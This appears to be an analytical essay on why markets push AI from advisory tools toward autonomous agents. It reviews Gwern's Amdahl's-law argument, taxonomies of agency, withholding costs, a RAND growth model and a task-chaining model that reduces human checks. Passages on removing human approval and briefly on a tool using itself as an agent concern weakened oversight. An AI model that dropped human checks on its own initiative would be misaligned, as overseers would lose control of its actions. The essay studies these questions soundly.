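# Economic pressure on each component of AI agency: autonomy, horizon, generality and memory

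## The argument that markets turn tools into agents

A Tool AI gives information or proposals and leaves every action to a person. An Agent AI takes actions itself, through software or machines, to pursue a goal someone has given it. A navigation app that lists routes is a Tool AI, and a self-driving taxi is an Agent AI. Since about 2011, people worried about the dangers of advanced AI have argued over whether the world could make do with Tool AI, which looks easier to control. The best-known argument that it could not is economic. An AI that does a job is usually worth more than one that explains how to do it, so developers who sell only advice should lose customers to developers who sell action.

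Most current systems of both kinds rest on language models. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By itself it produces text and nothing else. Tool calls change that. A tool call is a piece of output in a fixed format, such as a request to search the web or run a program. Surrounding software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as new text. (The "tool" here is the search engine or the program. The phrase has nothing to do with Tool AI.)

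The argument that markets turn tools into agents predates the systems that people in 2026 call agents, which are mostly language models called repeatedly in a loop. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), describes an agent that reads files, calls a tool, writes a result, then reads again and revises until it finishes the task. According to the article, one goal from a person can set off dozens of calls. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, calls agents a layer on top of language models.

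### Karnofsky's proposal

The idea of Tool AI grew out of a phone call and emails between Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn in May and June 2011. Karnofsky worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Tallinn, a programmer, supported the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to act on the world in pursuit of a goal, so somebody had to get the goal exactly right. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed why such an AI would have to act at all.

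Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps. The user enters a destination, and the program scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then add constraints, choose a different route or ignore the suggestion. Google Maps plans routes far better than its user does, but it "doesn't drive your car".

A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned the example into a contrast between two programs. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what would probably follow from it and which other actions score well. The agent executes A. The programs differ only in this last instruction, so a programmer who can separate the calculation from the execution can choose to write either one. Karnofsky thought that nearly all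 existing software allowed this separation. IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well display its candidate answers with their scores. He concluded that tool mode should be the default picture of how a general AI would work.

Some critics told him that an AI must act to collect data. He replied that a tool can take its data as fixed and recommend collecting more, and that its developers could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. The second reply is a bigger concession than it looks, because it describes a tool that gains autonomy gradually as it proves reliable.

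The other reply concerned competition. Tallinn had already suggested in 2011 that rival groups would be under heavy pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for human input. Karnofsky agreed but thought the pressure hardly relevant, because the first reckless owner of such a system would probably win outright. Tallinn had also pointed out that turning a tool into an agent takes little work: a trivial "master" program can repeatedly ask the tool for the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky did not think any reasonable person would be tempted to connect Google Maps to a car in that way. However, many people now use roughly this kind of program at work, in the form of a language model that calls tools in a loop.

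Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and classed the proposal as a kind of planning oracle. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote the answer that centred on markets.

### The economic half of Gwern's reply

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that first appeared in 2016, accepts that people can build Tool AIs and denies that they will stick with them. The title is a figure of speech: the wanting is done by users and competitors. (The post *Tools want to become agents* makes a separate argument under a similar name, that the best plan a Tool AI could find might be to use itself as an agent. Gwern's economic case needs no scheming software.)

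It starts from Amdahl's law, a piece of arithmetic from computer engineering about what happens when someone speeds up only part of a process. If a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large s grows, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p), because the untouched part still takes as long as before. Gwern applies this to a trading algorithm with a human overseer who accounts for half the delay in each decision. Here p is 0.5, and the ceiling is 2. No improvement to the algorithm will ever make the firm's decisions more than twice as fast while the overseer stays.

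The source of the pressure is easier to see in a slower example. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to do a job and a person takes another ten to approve it.

| Speed of the AI | Total time | Speed-up so far | Person's share of the time | Further speed-up if the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 20 minutes | none | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 11 minutes | 1.8 times | 91% | 11 times |
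| 100 times faster | 10.1 minutes | 1.98 times | 99% | 101 times |

In the last column, the gain from removing the person rises from a doubling to a hundredfold as the AI improves, even though the person works no slower than before. Gwern infers that at some point a firm will accept an AI that is worse in other respects if it can run without supervision. He interprets the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital the same way, arguing that no firm in that business could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so when the software went wrong, nobody could step in before the losses mounted.

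The arithmetic is correct, but it is unclear how often real workplaces fit it. The formula assumes that the AI and the person take turns, and that the person's part never shrinks. A supervisor who approves fifty actions at once, checks one in ten, or reviews yesterday's output while the AI does today's work adds much less delay. Customers must also be willing to pay for speed. They clearly are in high-frequency trading, where microseconds decide who gets the trade. But a law firm that has cut its time on a contract from two weeks to a day, nearly all of it a lawyer's reading time, may not lose much business to a rival that takes a minute.

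Gwern adds that the person eventually stops improving the result. His example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. People who mostly approve a program's choices also lose the skill to object, like drivers who follow GPS directions without looking up. The argument is persuasive for chess, where fixed rules and an undisputed winner after every game let everyone see when the human became a liability, but most office work has no comparable score.

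The remaining economic premise is that buyers want results rather than advice. Gwern writes that people want the money from a trade rather than excellent advice on which stock to hold for a few microseconds, and that they want to be at their destination without having driven there rather than to get directions. Buyers accept advice as a substitute for the result, and will drop it when they can get the result directly. More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website for the book If Anyone Builds It, states the same premise, explaining that AI laboratories work on agents because it makes business sense and their users want it.

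One of Gwern's examples fits the premise badly. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results). The new system took account of the later effects of its recommendations, and its lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. This is good evidence that training on consequences is worthwhile, but not that buyers want to hand over the action, because viewers still chose what to click.

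Gwern allows for exceptions in unusual situations, or where there is legal regulation, fear of rare but very bad outcomes, or worry about correlated failures, such as someone hacking an entire drone fleet. Correlated failure deserves more weight than he gives it. An insurer can average over the mistakes of a thousand human drivers because they make them separately, but a thousand cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at once. For a buyer who would bear that loss, human approval may be worth requiring even if it doubles the time.

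Gwern says these things "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but that the pressure remains. The economic half of the argument is therefore a claim about direction, with no date, and an industry that still insisted on human approval in twenty years would not refute it. His favourite case does at least show the direction. The US military had promised to keep a human in every decision to use lethal force, but it struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots to do so. By 2019, by Gwern's account, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

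### The intelligence half

Gwern's other argument, which he considers more important, is that Tool AIs will be less clever as well as slower, because learning involves many decisions and a system that can make those decisions learns better. A cautious buyer might put up with a slower tool if it were just as clever.

Gwern's short proof is that an Agent AI can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a Tool AI. So it can match any Tool AI where action is useless and beat it where action helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to refrain from acting, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploring.

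He then sorts the useful kinds of action into five levels:

- Inside a single computation, a neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on (the technique called attention) and how long to keep computing before it answers.
- Inside training, a system can choose which examples to learn from next and how much to adjust itself after each batch.
- In the selection of data, it can ask for the examples that would teach it most.
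- In the design of the network, it can search for better architectures and settings than human engineers would pick by hand.
- In the outside environment, it can run experiments and learn from what happens.

The mathematics is clearest at the data level. One example is finding the cut-off point on a line that separates two classes. A learner given random labelled points needs a number roughly proportional to 1/ε to reduce its error to ε. If it can choose which points are labelled, it can pick the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, which halves its uncertainty with every label, so the number it needs is proportional to log(1/ε). For an error of 1%, that means about seven examples instead of on the order of a hundred. Real problems are messier, and the savings are usually smaller.

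For the outermost level, Gwern points to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned by predicting the moves in records of human games, which made it a Tool AI in his terms. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could try positions that no human game contained. He also imagines a data set of random robot arm movements. Hardly any would end in a successful grip, so a system confined to that data would have almost nothing to learn from. A system that could make its best attempt, see the result and try again would learn to grip.

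Much of this is true of machine learning but irrelevant to Karnofsky's definition, which restricts what a finished system does with its answer. Four of the five levels concern how the system learns or computes that answer. A route planner with attention, well-chosen training data and an automatically designed network would plan better routes, but it would still only display them. Nearly every language model uses attention, including those that only answer questions, so if attention counted as agency, almost no language model would be a Tool AI. Even AlphaGo ran its experiments on a simulated board rather than in the physical world.

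Gwern responds to this sort of complaint by disputing the boundary between tools and agents. Google Maps, he notes, belongs to a company that runs constant experiments on users and earns money from their traffic. Millions of drivers follow its directions, their driving changes the traffic, and the company collects data on the changed traffic. He suggests that Google Maps has become a "secret agent". This argument has some merit, and it is a reason to be wary of treating tools as harmless. But if Google Maps is already an Agent AI, then a market can turn tools into agents while drivers still control their cars, so his prediction that people will stop approving actions needs separate support.

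The short proof also has a gap, which Gwern partly fills. It compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool without accounting for the resources needed to build and train each. Gwern concedes that systems with more freedom to choose are harder to build and can need far more computation to train, but he expects the advantage of agents to grow as data sets and hardware grow.

### Does prediction do the heavy lifting?

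The computer scientist Boaz Barak objected to this argument in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), where he compared intelligence to physical strength. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, though the forklift has no aims of its own. A language model could likewise lend intelligence to whoever uses it, human or AI.

The technical reason is that learning to predict text uses data that already exists, so a developer can run trillions of small adjustments without waiting for anything to happen in the world. Nobody could run that many if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. If intelligence grows with the computation spent on training, most of it must therefore come from prediction. Barak put the share at 99.9% for an agent built on GPT-4, and described the agent part as a thin layer of adaptation on top. He disagreed with Gwern's view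 that the two compete, and thought they specialise instead.

Barak did not dispute the economic half of the argument. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that he did not claim Tool AIs alone could provide the same economic benefits. One commenter inferred that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do it. Cheaper tools therefore also make it cheaper to build agents.

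Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning from text alone. His essay argues that people write most text and people pursue goals, so a model that predicts their writing well has to reproduce some of their goal-directed behaviour. A middle position in the discussion of *Decision Transformer Tool AIs Are Secret Agent AIs* seems about right. It holds that a model trained only on existing data is somewhat goal-directed, because it must simulate goal-directed people, but less so than one that developers train by rewarding its own attempts.

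Since 2023, developers have moved a long way towards training models by rewarding their attempts at tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of ever-larger prediction training to 2018–2023 and describes a large shift to reinforcement learning afterwards. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. Scale AI, which supplies training data to large developers, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that most of its work now goes into reinforcement learning that teaches models to complete tasks. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor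 used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

Barak's 99.9% is therefore out of date, and for some models the proportions may have reversed. His picture of the structure has held up better, since three generations of OpenAI products on one base model look very much like one forklift with a succession of drivers. His point about cost also holds, as the Oxford title suggests, though Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that its efficiency has probably improved a good deal. The intelligence half of Gwern's argument looks stronger than it did in 2023, but only in the narrower form that practice at tasks makes models better at tasks. Developers still make a commercial choice about whether to sell the resulting model as an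 adviser or as an agent.

### One word for several products

The economic half of the argument has held up well as a forecast of that choice. 新智元 reports that on OpenRouter, a gateway between developers and about 70 model suppliers, agents' token use caught up with people's on 6 February 2026 and was about five times as large by 10 August.

But Gwern treats agency as a single quantity that buyers want more of, when it combines autonomy, horizon (the length of task an AI can see through), generality and memory. The examples involve some of these without the others. The trading firm gains by not waiting for approval, but it has no evident need for software that picks its own strategy, and it could erase the program's records every night without slowing its trades. The passenger wants to reach the destination without driving, but still wants to choose it and has no use for a taxi that can also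 draft contracts. AlphaGo took no instructions during a game, but it could only play Go. Gwern's premises imply that customers will pay for agency, but they don't establish which of the four components customers are paying for.

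## Four components of agency and what it costs to withhold one

To find out which component of agency customers pay for, we need to define the components so that a product can have a lot of one and little of another.

Autonomy is freedom to work without a person's involvement. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the system is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also imagine a highly autonomous agent with little capability, which can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background of an application, doing large numbers of sums with nobody watching.

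There are two kinds of autonomy. Execution autonomy is freedom to carry out the steps of a task without a person approving each one. Planning autonomy is freedom to decide what to do, how to do it and what counts as done, including whether to start work unasked. An agent that converts 4,000 files by a method its user has specified has plenty of execution autonomy and almost no planning autonomy. An agent has planning autonomy but very little execution autonomy if it studies a company's accounts, decides by itself that late invoices are the problem worth solving, and then asks permission before sending each reminder.

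Published scales often combine the two. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent when needed. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, then a consultant who comments on the agent's plan, then an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can read the logs but cannot intervene. Planning and execution pass to the agent together on this scale, so the file converter does not fit naturally on it. A scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, leaves out who chose the task. As Lassiter and Bent (2026) summarise it in their survey *Defining AI Agents*, it runs from systems that only recommend, through systems that act if a person approves or unless a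 person stops them, to systems that act alone.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object to ranking autonomy on a single scale because a robot may find its own way around while people still set its goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also separates deciding what to do from deciding how to do it. In about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, people mostly made the first kind of decision and Claude mostly made the second. Choosing an approach is a borderline case. It belongs to planning autonomy because it often determines what the customer gets, though it can look like a decision about how to do the work.

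Horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, and researchers usually measure it by how long the task takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. An AI with a 50% time horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a working day, though it may need only ten minutes for each.

Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which one system works well. Memory is information that an AI keeps and uses later. It may last only for one task, like an agent's notes on which files it has already checked. It may carry over between sessions, like a user's preferred writing style, or it may be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

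Autonomy is largely a matter of permission, while horizon and generality are mostly abilities. A developer can remove execution autonomy by adding an approval button. To shorten the horizon, the developer has to cut off long runs or avoid training the system for long tasks. Memory depends on both permission and ability, because the system must be allowed to store conversations and be able to find the relevant one.

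### How other lists divide agency

The most similar published list is in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Their four dimensions are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each with levels from 0 to 5. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment. They determine its level from how much the system can change and whether it operates in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly in the physical world.

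| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Only observes | No goal | No useful ability |
| 1 | One automated task, the rest under direct oversight | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | Small effects through people, or moderate ones in a simulation | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A family of similar tasks, such as board games |
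| 3 | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Small physical effects, moderate ones through people, or near-total control of a simulation | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Moderate physical effects, or near-total control through people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
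| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Near-total control of a physical environment | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

Their ratings of real systems show that a system can score much higher on some dimensions than on others. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for everything except generality, where it gets 2. ChatGPT-3.5, which only chats, gets 3 for generality but 2 for autonomy. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for each of the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the rest.

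Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give horizon and memory no scales of their own. They suggest using the length of an AI's plans, compared with what people need for similar tasks, as a proxy for goal complexity. But goal complexity also covers the number of objectives to balance and the constraints to respect, so a short task can be more complex than a long one. They treat memory only as something that raises goal complexity, because an agent that remembers can carry out plans over time. That may be adequate for governance, but it overlooks memory as a feature people might well pay for on its own. A chatbot that recalls its user's allergies is more useful than one that forgets them, even if it never pursues a longer goal.

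The four components leave out efficacy. A coding agent in a sealed test environment and an identical agent connected to a bank's payment system can have the same autonomy, horizon, generality and memory but differ enormously in value and danger. The customer often controls this difference by deciding what to connect the agent to. Efficacy also does not separate Tool AI from Agent AI well. An adviser with near-total influence over the people who carry out its advice would get a 4 for efficacy, the same as the Waymo car.

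Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, had earlier named four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic. Underspecification is the degree to which it can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were built to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time, and predictions far into the future. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopted these four characteristics as its working description of an agent.

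They use a literature review as an example. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system does all of this once given the topic. They use factory robots to distinguish agency from autonomy, since the robots work for long periods without an operator but make only the product they were set up to make.

| Component | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chan and colleagues | Lassiter and Bent |
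|---|---|---|---|
| Execution autonomy | Autonomy | Directness of impact | Autonomy |
| Planning autonomy | Autonomy, and the top level of goal complexity | Underspecification | Parts of autonomy and goal-directed behaviour |
| Horizon | Part of goal complexity | Long-term planning | Part of goal-directed behaviour |
| Generality | Generality | Absent | Part of learning and adaptation |
| Memory | An aid to goal complexity | Absent | Part of temporal coherence, meaning consistency over time |
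| No counterpart among the four | Efficacy | Goal-directedness | Environmental interaction |

Chan and colleagues left generality out because they were describing agency, not usefulness. They thought that systems able to work across many tasks were plausibly more useful "regardless of how agentic they are". That usefulness is a good reason to include generality when the question is about demand.

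They also gave two economic reasons to expect more agentic systems, and each supports a different component. An agentic system is cheaper to run because it needs less human intervention, which is mostly an argument for execution autonomy. It can also search among solutions that nobody specified, as AlphaGo did when it beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that confused people. This is an argument for planning autonomy, and a firm could accept either argument without the other.

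### Four systems that have some components and lack others

| System | Execution autonomy | Planning autonomy | Horizon | Generality | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High | None | Seconds | One task | A set temperature |
| Chess engine playing online | High | Only within the game | One game | One game | The game so far |
| One-shot research assistant | High, for looking things up | Chooses sources and structure | Days | Wide | Lost after each task |
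| Chatbot that remembers its user | None | Very little | Minutes | Wide | Years of conversations |

A thermostat can switch a boiler on and off for ten years without anyone's approval, but its horizon is still a few seconds because it repeats a short task rather than completing a long one. A person doing the same job would look at a thermometer, flip a switch, and later do it again. A thermostat that learns when the household gets up has gained some memory but hardly any autonomy, horizon or generality.

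A chess engine is a Tool AI when it displays its best move on an analysis board, and an Agent AI when it is connected to a chess server and plays the move itself. Its strength and range are the same in both cases, so it is one of the few products in which execution autonomy varies by itself. Its planning autonomy is limited, because it picks its own strategy but cannot change its goal, for example by preferring a draw to a win.

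Suppose an AI research assistant reads 200 web pages, writes a report that would have taken an analyst two days, and then keeps no memory of the work. A person still decides what to do about the report. This assistant is a Tool AI with a long horizon and wide generality, unless looking things up counts as taking action. Customers could therefore push developers towards much longer tasks and much broader systems without pushing them to build systems that act instead of advising.

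The same is true of demand for memory. The chatbot in the last row becomes more useful as it learns about its user's job, family and health, but it still only answers questions.

### Withholding cost

The withholding cost of a component is the value lost when a developer caps that component and leaves the others unchanged. This cost depends on where the cap is. For example, much less value is lost when a chatbot forgets everything after a month than when it forgets everything after each reply.

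The cost of withholding a component also depends on what other developers do. Suppose an assistant is worth $100 a month to a customer, and $5 of that comes from memory. If every developer removes memory, the customer is $5 worse off and will probably keep paying for some assistant. This is the common withholding cost. If only one developer removes memory and rivals charge the same price, that developer's customers can get $5 more value by switching, and the developer may lose their whole subscription. This is the lone withholding cost, which is much bigger in this example. It can also be smaller, if switching is a nuisance or some customers prefer a product without memory.

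The cost of withholding several components is not the sum of the costs of withholding each one. A product might be worth 10 with neither execution autonomy nor a long horizon, 20 with either one, and 100 with both. Such numbers are plausible when each component depends on the other for much of its value. Freedom to act adds little to a system that loses track of its task after five minutes, and a system that can work for a week loses most of its appeal if somebody must approve every step.

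Removing either component reduces the value from 100 to 20, a loss of 80. The two losses sum to 160, but together the components add only 90 to the bare product. The sum is higher because 70 of the value exists only when both components are present, and each loss includes that 70.

The same component adds only 10 to the bare product. A study of a simple chatbot could therefore find that execution autonomy is worth 10, while a study of a mature agent finds that it is worth 80, and both would be right.

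With two components, at least the order comes out the same from either end. With three, it can reverse:

| Components present | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Execution autonomy only, or long horizon only | 15 |
| Memory only | 25 |
| Memory with one of the others | 30 |
| Execution autonomy and long horizon | 90 |
| All three | 105 |

Memory is the most valuable component to add to the bare product, where it adds 15 and each of the others adds 5. It is the least valuable component of the full product, because removing it reduces the value by 15, while removing either of the others reduces it by 75. Any ranking of components by the cost of withholding them therefore applies only to a particular product at a particular time. As agents get better, a component can move from the bottom of the ranking to the top without any change in what it does.

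The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain in game theory, averages what each component adds over every possible order of adding them. In the two-component example, a component adds 10 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so each gets 45, and the shares sum to 90. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but a bad guide for a developer deciding whether to cap a component, because withholding either one from a system that has both loses 80, not 45.

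The Shapley value also needs a lot of data. Splitting autonomy in two gives five components and 32 possible combinations, most of which nobody sells. Calculating withholding costs requires data on only six of these, the full product and the five versions that each lack one component.

In a laboratory, researchers can test every combination of an agent's parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five software parts of a language-model agent: tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On 100 maths questions, a small model got 24% right with all five parts and 42% without the planning part, so removing planning raised its score by 18 percentage points. The Shapley value of the planning part was only minus 5.7 points, because it did less harm in other combinations. The experiment shows that removing a part can improve an agent, but it is limited evidence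 about autonomy and memory, because a planning module is not the same as autonomy in planning, and short maths questions make little use of memory. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tested whether Shapley values are meaningful by comparing them with another model's ratings of the planning, reasoning and action modules, and found correlations of 0.67 to 0.81.

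### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

A growth model from RAND, an American research institute, estimates the value of agency for a whole economy. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where it can replace them. In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, and α is 0.35. In Agent World it is

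Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

where N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many human workers each one equals, somewhere between 1 and 10. If the agents amounted to as many workers as there are people, the bracket would double and output would immediately rise by about 57%, with capital and technology unchanged.

In Sytsma's model, the number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on hardware each year, and the price of hardware falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. From some date between 2026 and 2030, agents can also replicate themselves, which Sytsma represents by letting each unit of hardware support more agents as the price falls. At the strongest setting, halving the price doubles the number of agents per unit, in addition to the extra hardware that the same money buys.

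AI also affects research, where new ideas depend on effort and get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, an AI assistant makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, the agents do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people.

Sytsma simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045 in 1,000 runs, drawing the uncertain numbers at random. Average annual growth was 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was only 2.6 points, because a minority of runs with explosive growth raised the average. Those runs also greatly raised the headline figure, which is that Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as big as Tool World's. At the median growth rates of 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, it would be about 1.7 times as big after twenty years.

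In the equations, AI tools raise Tool World's output only through research, which employs about one worker in 200. Software that helps an accountant finish in half the time adds nothing directly to output. This assumption probably explains much of why Tool World grows only 0.2 percentage points faster than an economy with no new AI. A fairer version, in which tools also helped the other 199 workers, would grow faster and narrow the gap.

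In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster, by roughly 0.1 points on average. Sytsma attributes these runs to inefficient agents and too little computing hardware. Another possible reason is that the research equations give human researchers an AI assistant in Tool World but not in Agent World. When agents are scarce, Agent World therefore has too few agents and no AI assistants to make up for them. Gwern's point that an Agent AI can always act as a Tool AI implies that Agent World should not have this shortage. If it kept its tools, it might never grow more slowly than Tool World.

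In runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth barely improved. In runs where they made up more than 90%, the growth advantage by 2045 was huge, though the report variously gives it as more than 15, at least 25 and more than 30 percentage points a year. This comparison does not test the effect of partial adoption, because agents dominated research in runs where the random draws made them cheap or plentiful, and those draws would have raised growth anyway. Sytsma acknowledges that the model does not capture partial adoption or the transition between the two worlds.

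The model also assumes that developers have solved alignment, so the agents reliably do what people want, and that workers who lose their jobs move smoothly to other uses of their time. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits. Even so, safety and other benefits outside the model would justify Tool World through 2045 if they were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. That is a large sum, though small compared with the losses from a catastrophe, and where it falls in that range depends on how much society dislikes risk.

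A more basic problem is that the model can't show how much each component matters. Agent World's AI differs from Tool World's in three ways at once, since it is general rather than narrow, works without supervision and can replicate. The 3.8 points, like the 90 in the two-component example, are therefore a total that could be divided among the three changes in almost any way. The model has no parameters for horizon or memory. It assumes both by counting each agent as one or more full-time workers, since an agent that got lost after an hour or forgot its job every night could hardly count as one.

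The gap is also closer to the cost of everyone withholding agents than to the cost of one party doing so alone, since nobody in Tool World has agents. And it is measured in GDP, which may differ from what a customer would pay or what a developer would lose by adding an approval button.

Separating the effects of the components would require comparing intermediate worlds. In one, AI workers would be as general as in Agent World but would need a person to approve their actions. Output would then depend on how many agents one person could supervise. With two agents per person, most of Agent World's advantage might disappear, but with a thousand, the economy could keep much of the gain without giving agents full execution autonomy.

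## Execution autonomy: acting without approval

How many agents one person can supervise depends largely on how often the agents stop to ask for approval. Under step-by-step approval, a coding agent waits for an answer before it runs a command, changes a file or installs software. Some users face hundreds of these prompts in one session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and file systems. If each prompt takes ten seconds to read and answer, 300 of them take 50 minutes. Waiting for answers can delay the work even more, because an agent that asks at 11 p.m. may not get an answer until the next morning.

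The person often learns little from the approval prompt because it shows the command but not what the command will do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Verification cost is the human time and money needed to check an AI's work. Requiring a person to approve every step adds this cost at every step. The economic case for execution autonomy is that one check at the end is often enough.

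### One check for a chain of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that must complete a fixed sequence of steps and wants to use as little human time as possible. It can handle each step in one of three ways:

- Manual: a person does the step without AI.
- Augmented: AI does the step, and a person writes the request and checks the result.
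- Automated: AI does the step and uses the result in its next step, without anyone looking at it.

If each attempt at an augmented step takes a person t minutes of prompting and checking, and the AI succeeds with probability q, the step takes 1/q attempts on average, or t/q minutes.

An AI chain is a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output. For example, an AI might fetch some data, analyse it and draft a report, while the data scientist in charge reads only the report. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so the expected cost of a chain of n steps is

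t_n / (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n)

where t_n is the time needed to prompt and check the last step. In this model, a step can escape human checking only as part of a chain, so the length of the chains measures execution autonomy.

Suppose a job has three steps, each of which takes a person 4 minutes to prompt and check, and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time. If the person checks each step separately and repeats any that fail, the job takes an average of 3 × 4/0.9, or 13.3 minutes. If the AI runs all three steps as one chain, which also takes 4 minutes to prompt and check, the average is 4/0.9³, or 5.5 minutes. The chain takes less time because each attempt needs only one check, even though it fails more often than a single step (27% of the time instead of 10%).

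| Success rate per step | Three single checks | Two steps chained, one checked singly | One chain of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| 90% | 13.3 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 70% | 17.1 minutes | 13.9 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| 60% | 20.0 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
| 50% | 24.0 minutes | 24.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes |

The chain of three steps costs less than three single checks when q² is greater than 1/3, that is, when the success rate is above about 58%. Between 50% and 62%, chaining two steps and checking the other separately is cheapest. Below 50%, any AI step should get its own check.

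Chaining can also take work away from people who are better at it. Suppose a person could do the middle step by hand in 3 minutes, but would need 10 minutes for each of the others. Considered alone, the middle step should go to the person, because using the AI would take 4.4 minutes of human attention. But giving the step to the person breaks the chain, so the AI steps on either side now need a check each. The total is 4.4 + 3 + 4.4 ≈ 11.9 minutes, compared with 5.5 for the chain. The step therefore stays with the AI unless its success rate there falls below about 42%. Even if the person could do the middle step instantly, the total would be 8.9 minutes.

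A firm that had to approve every step would give the middle step back to the person and spend 11.9 minutes on the job. Withholding execution autonomy therefore adds 6.4 minutes in this example, more than half of the human time.

Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time. The fastest plan still has the AI chain all three steps. It takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to the human or the AI, whichever needs less time for that step alone.

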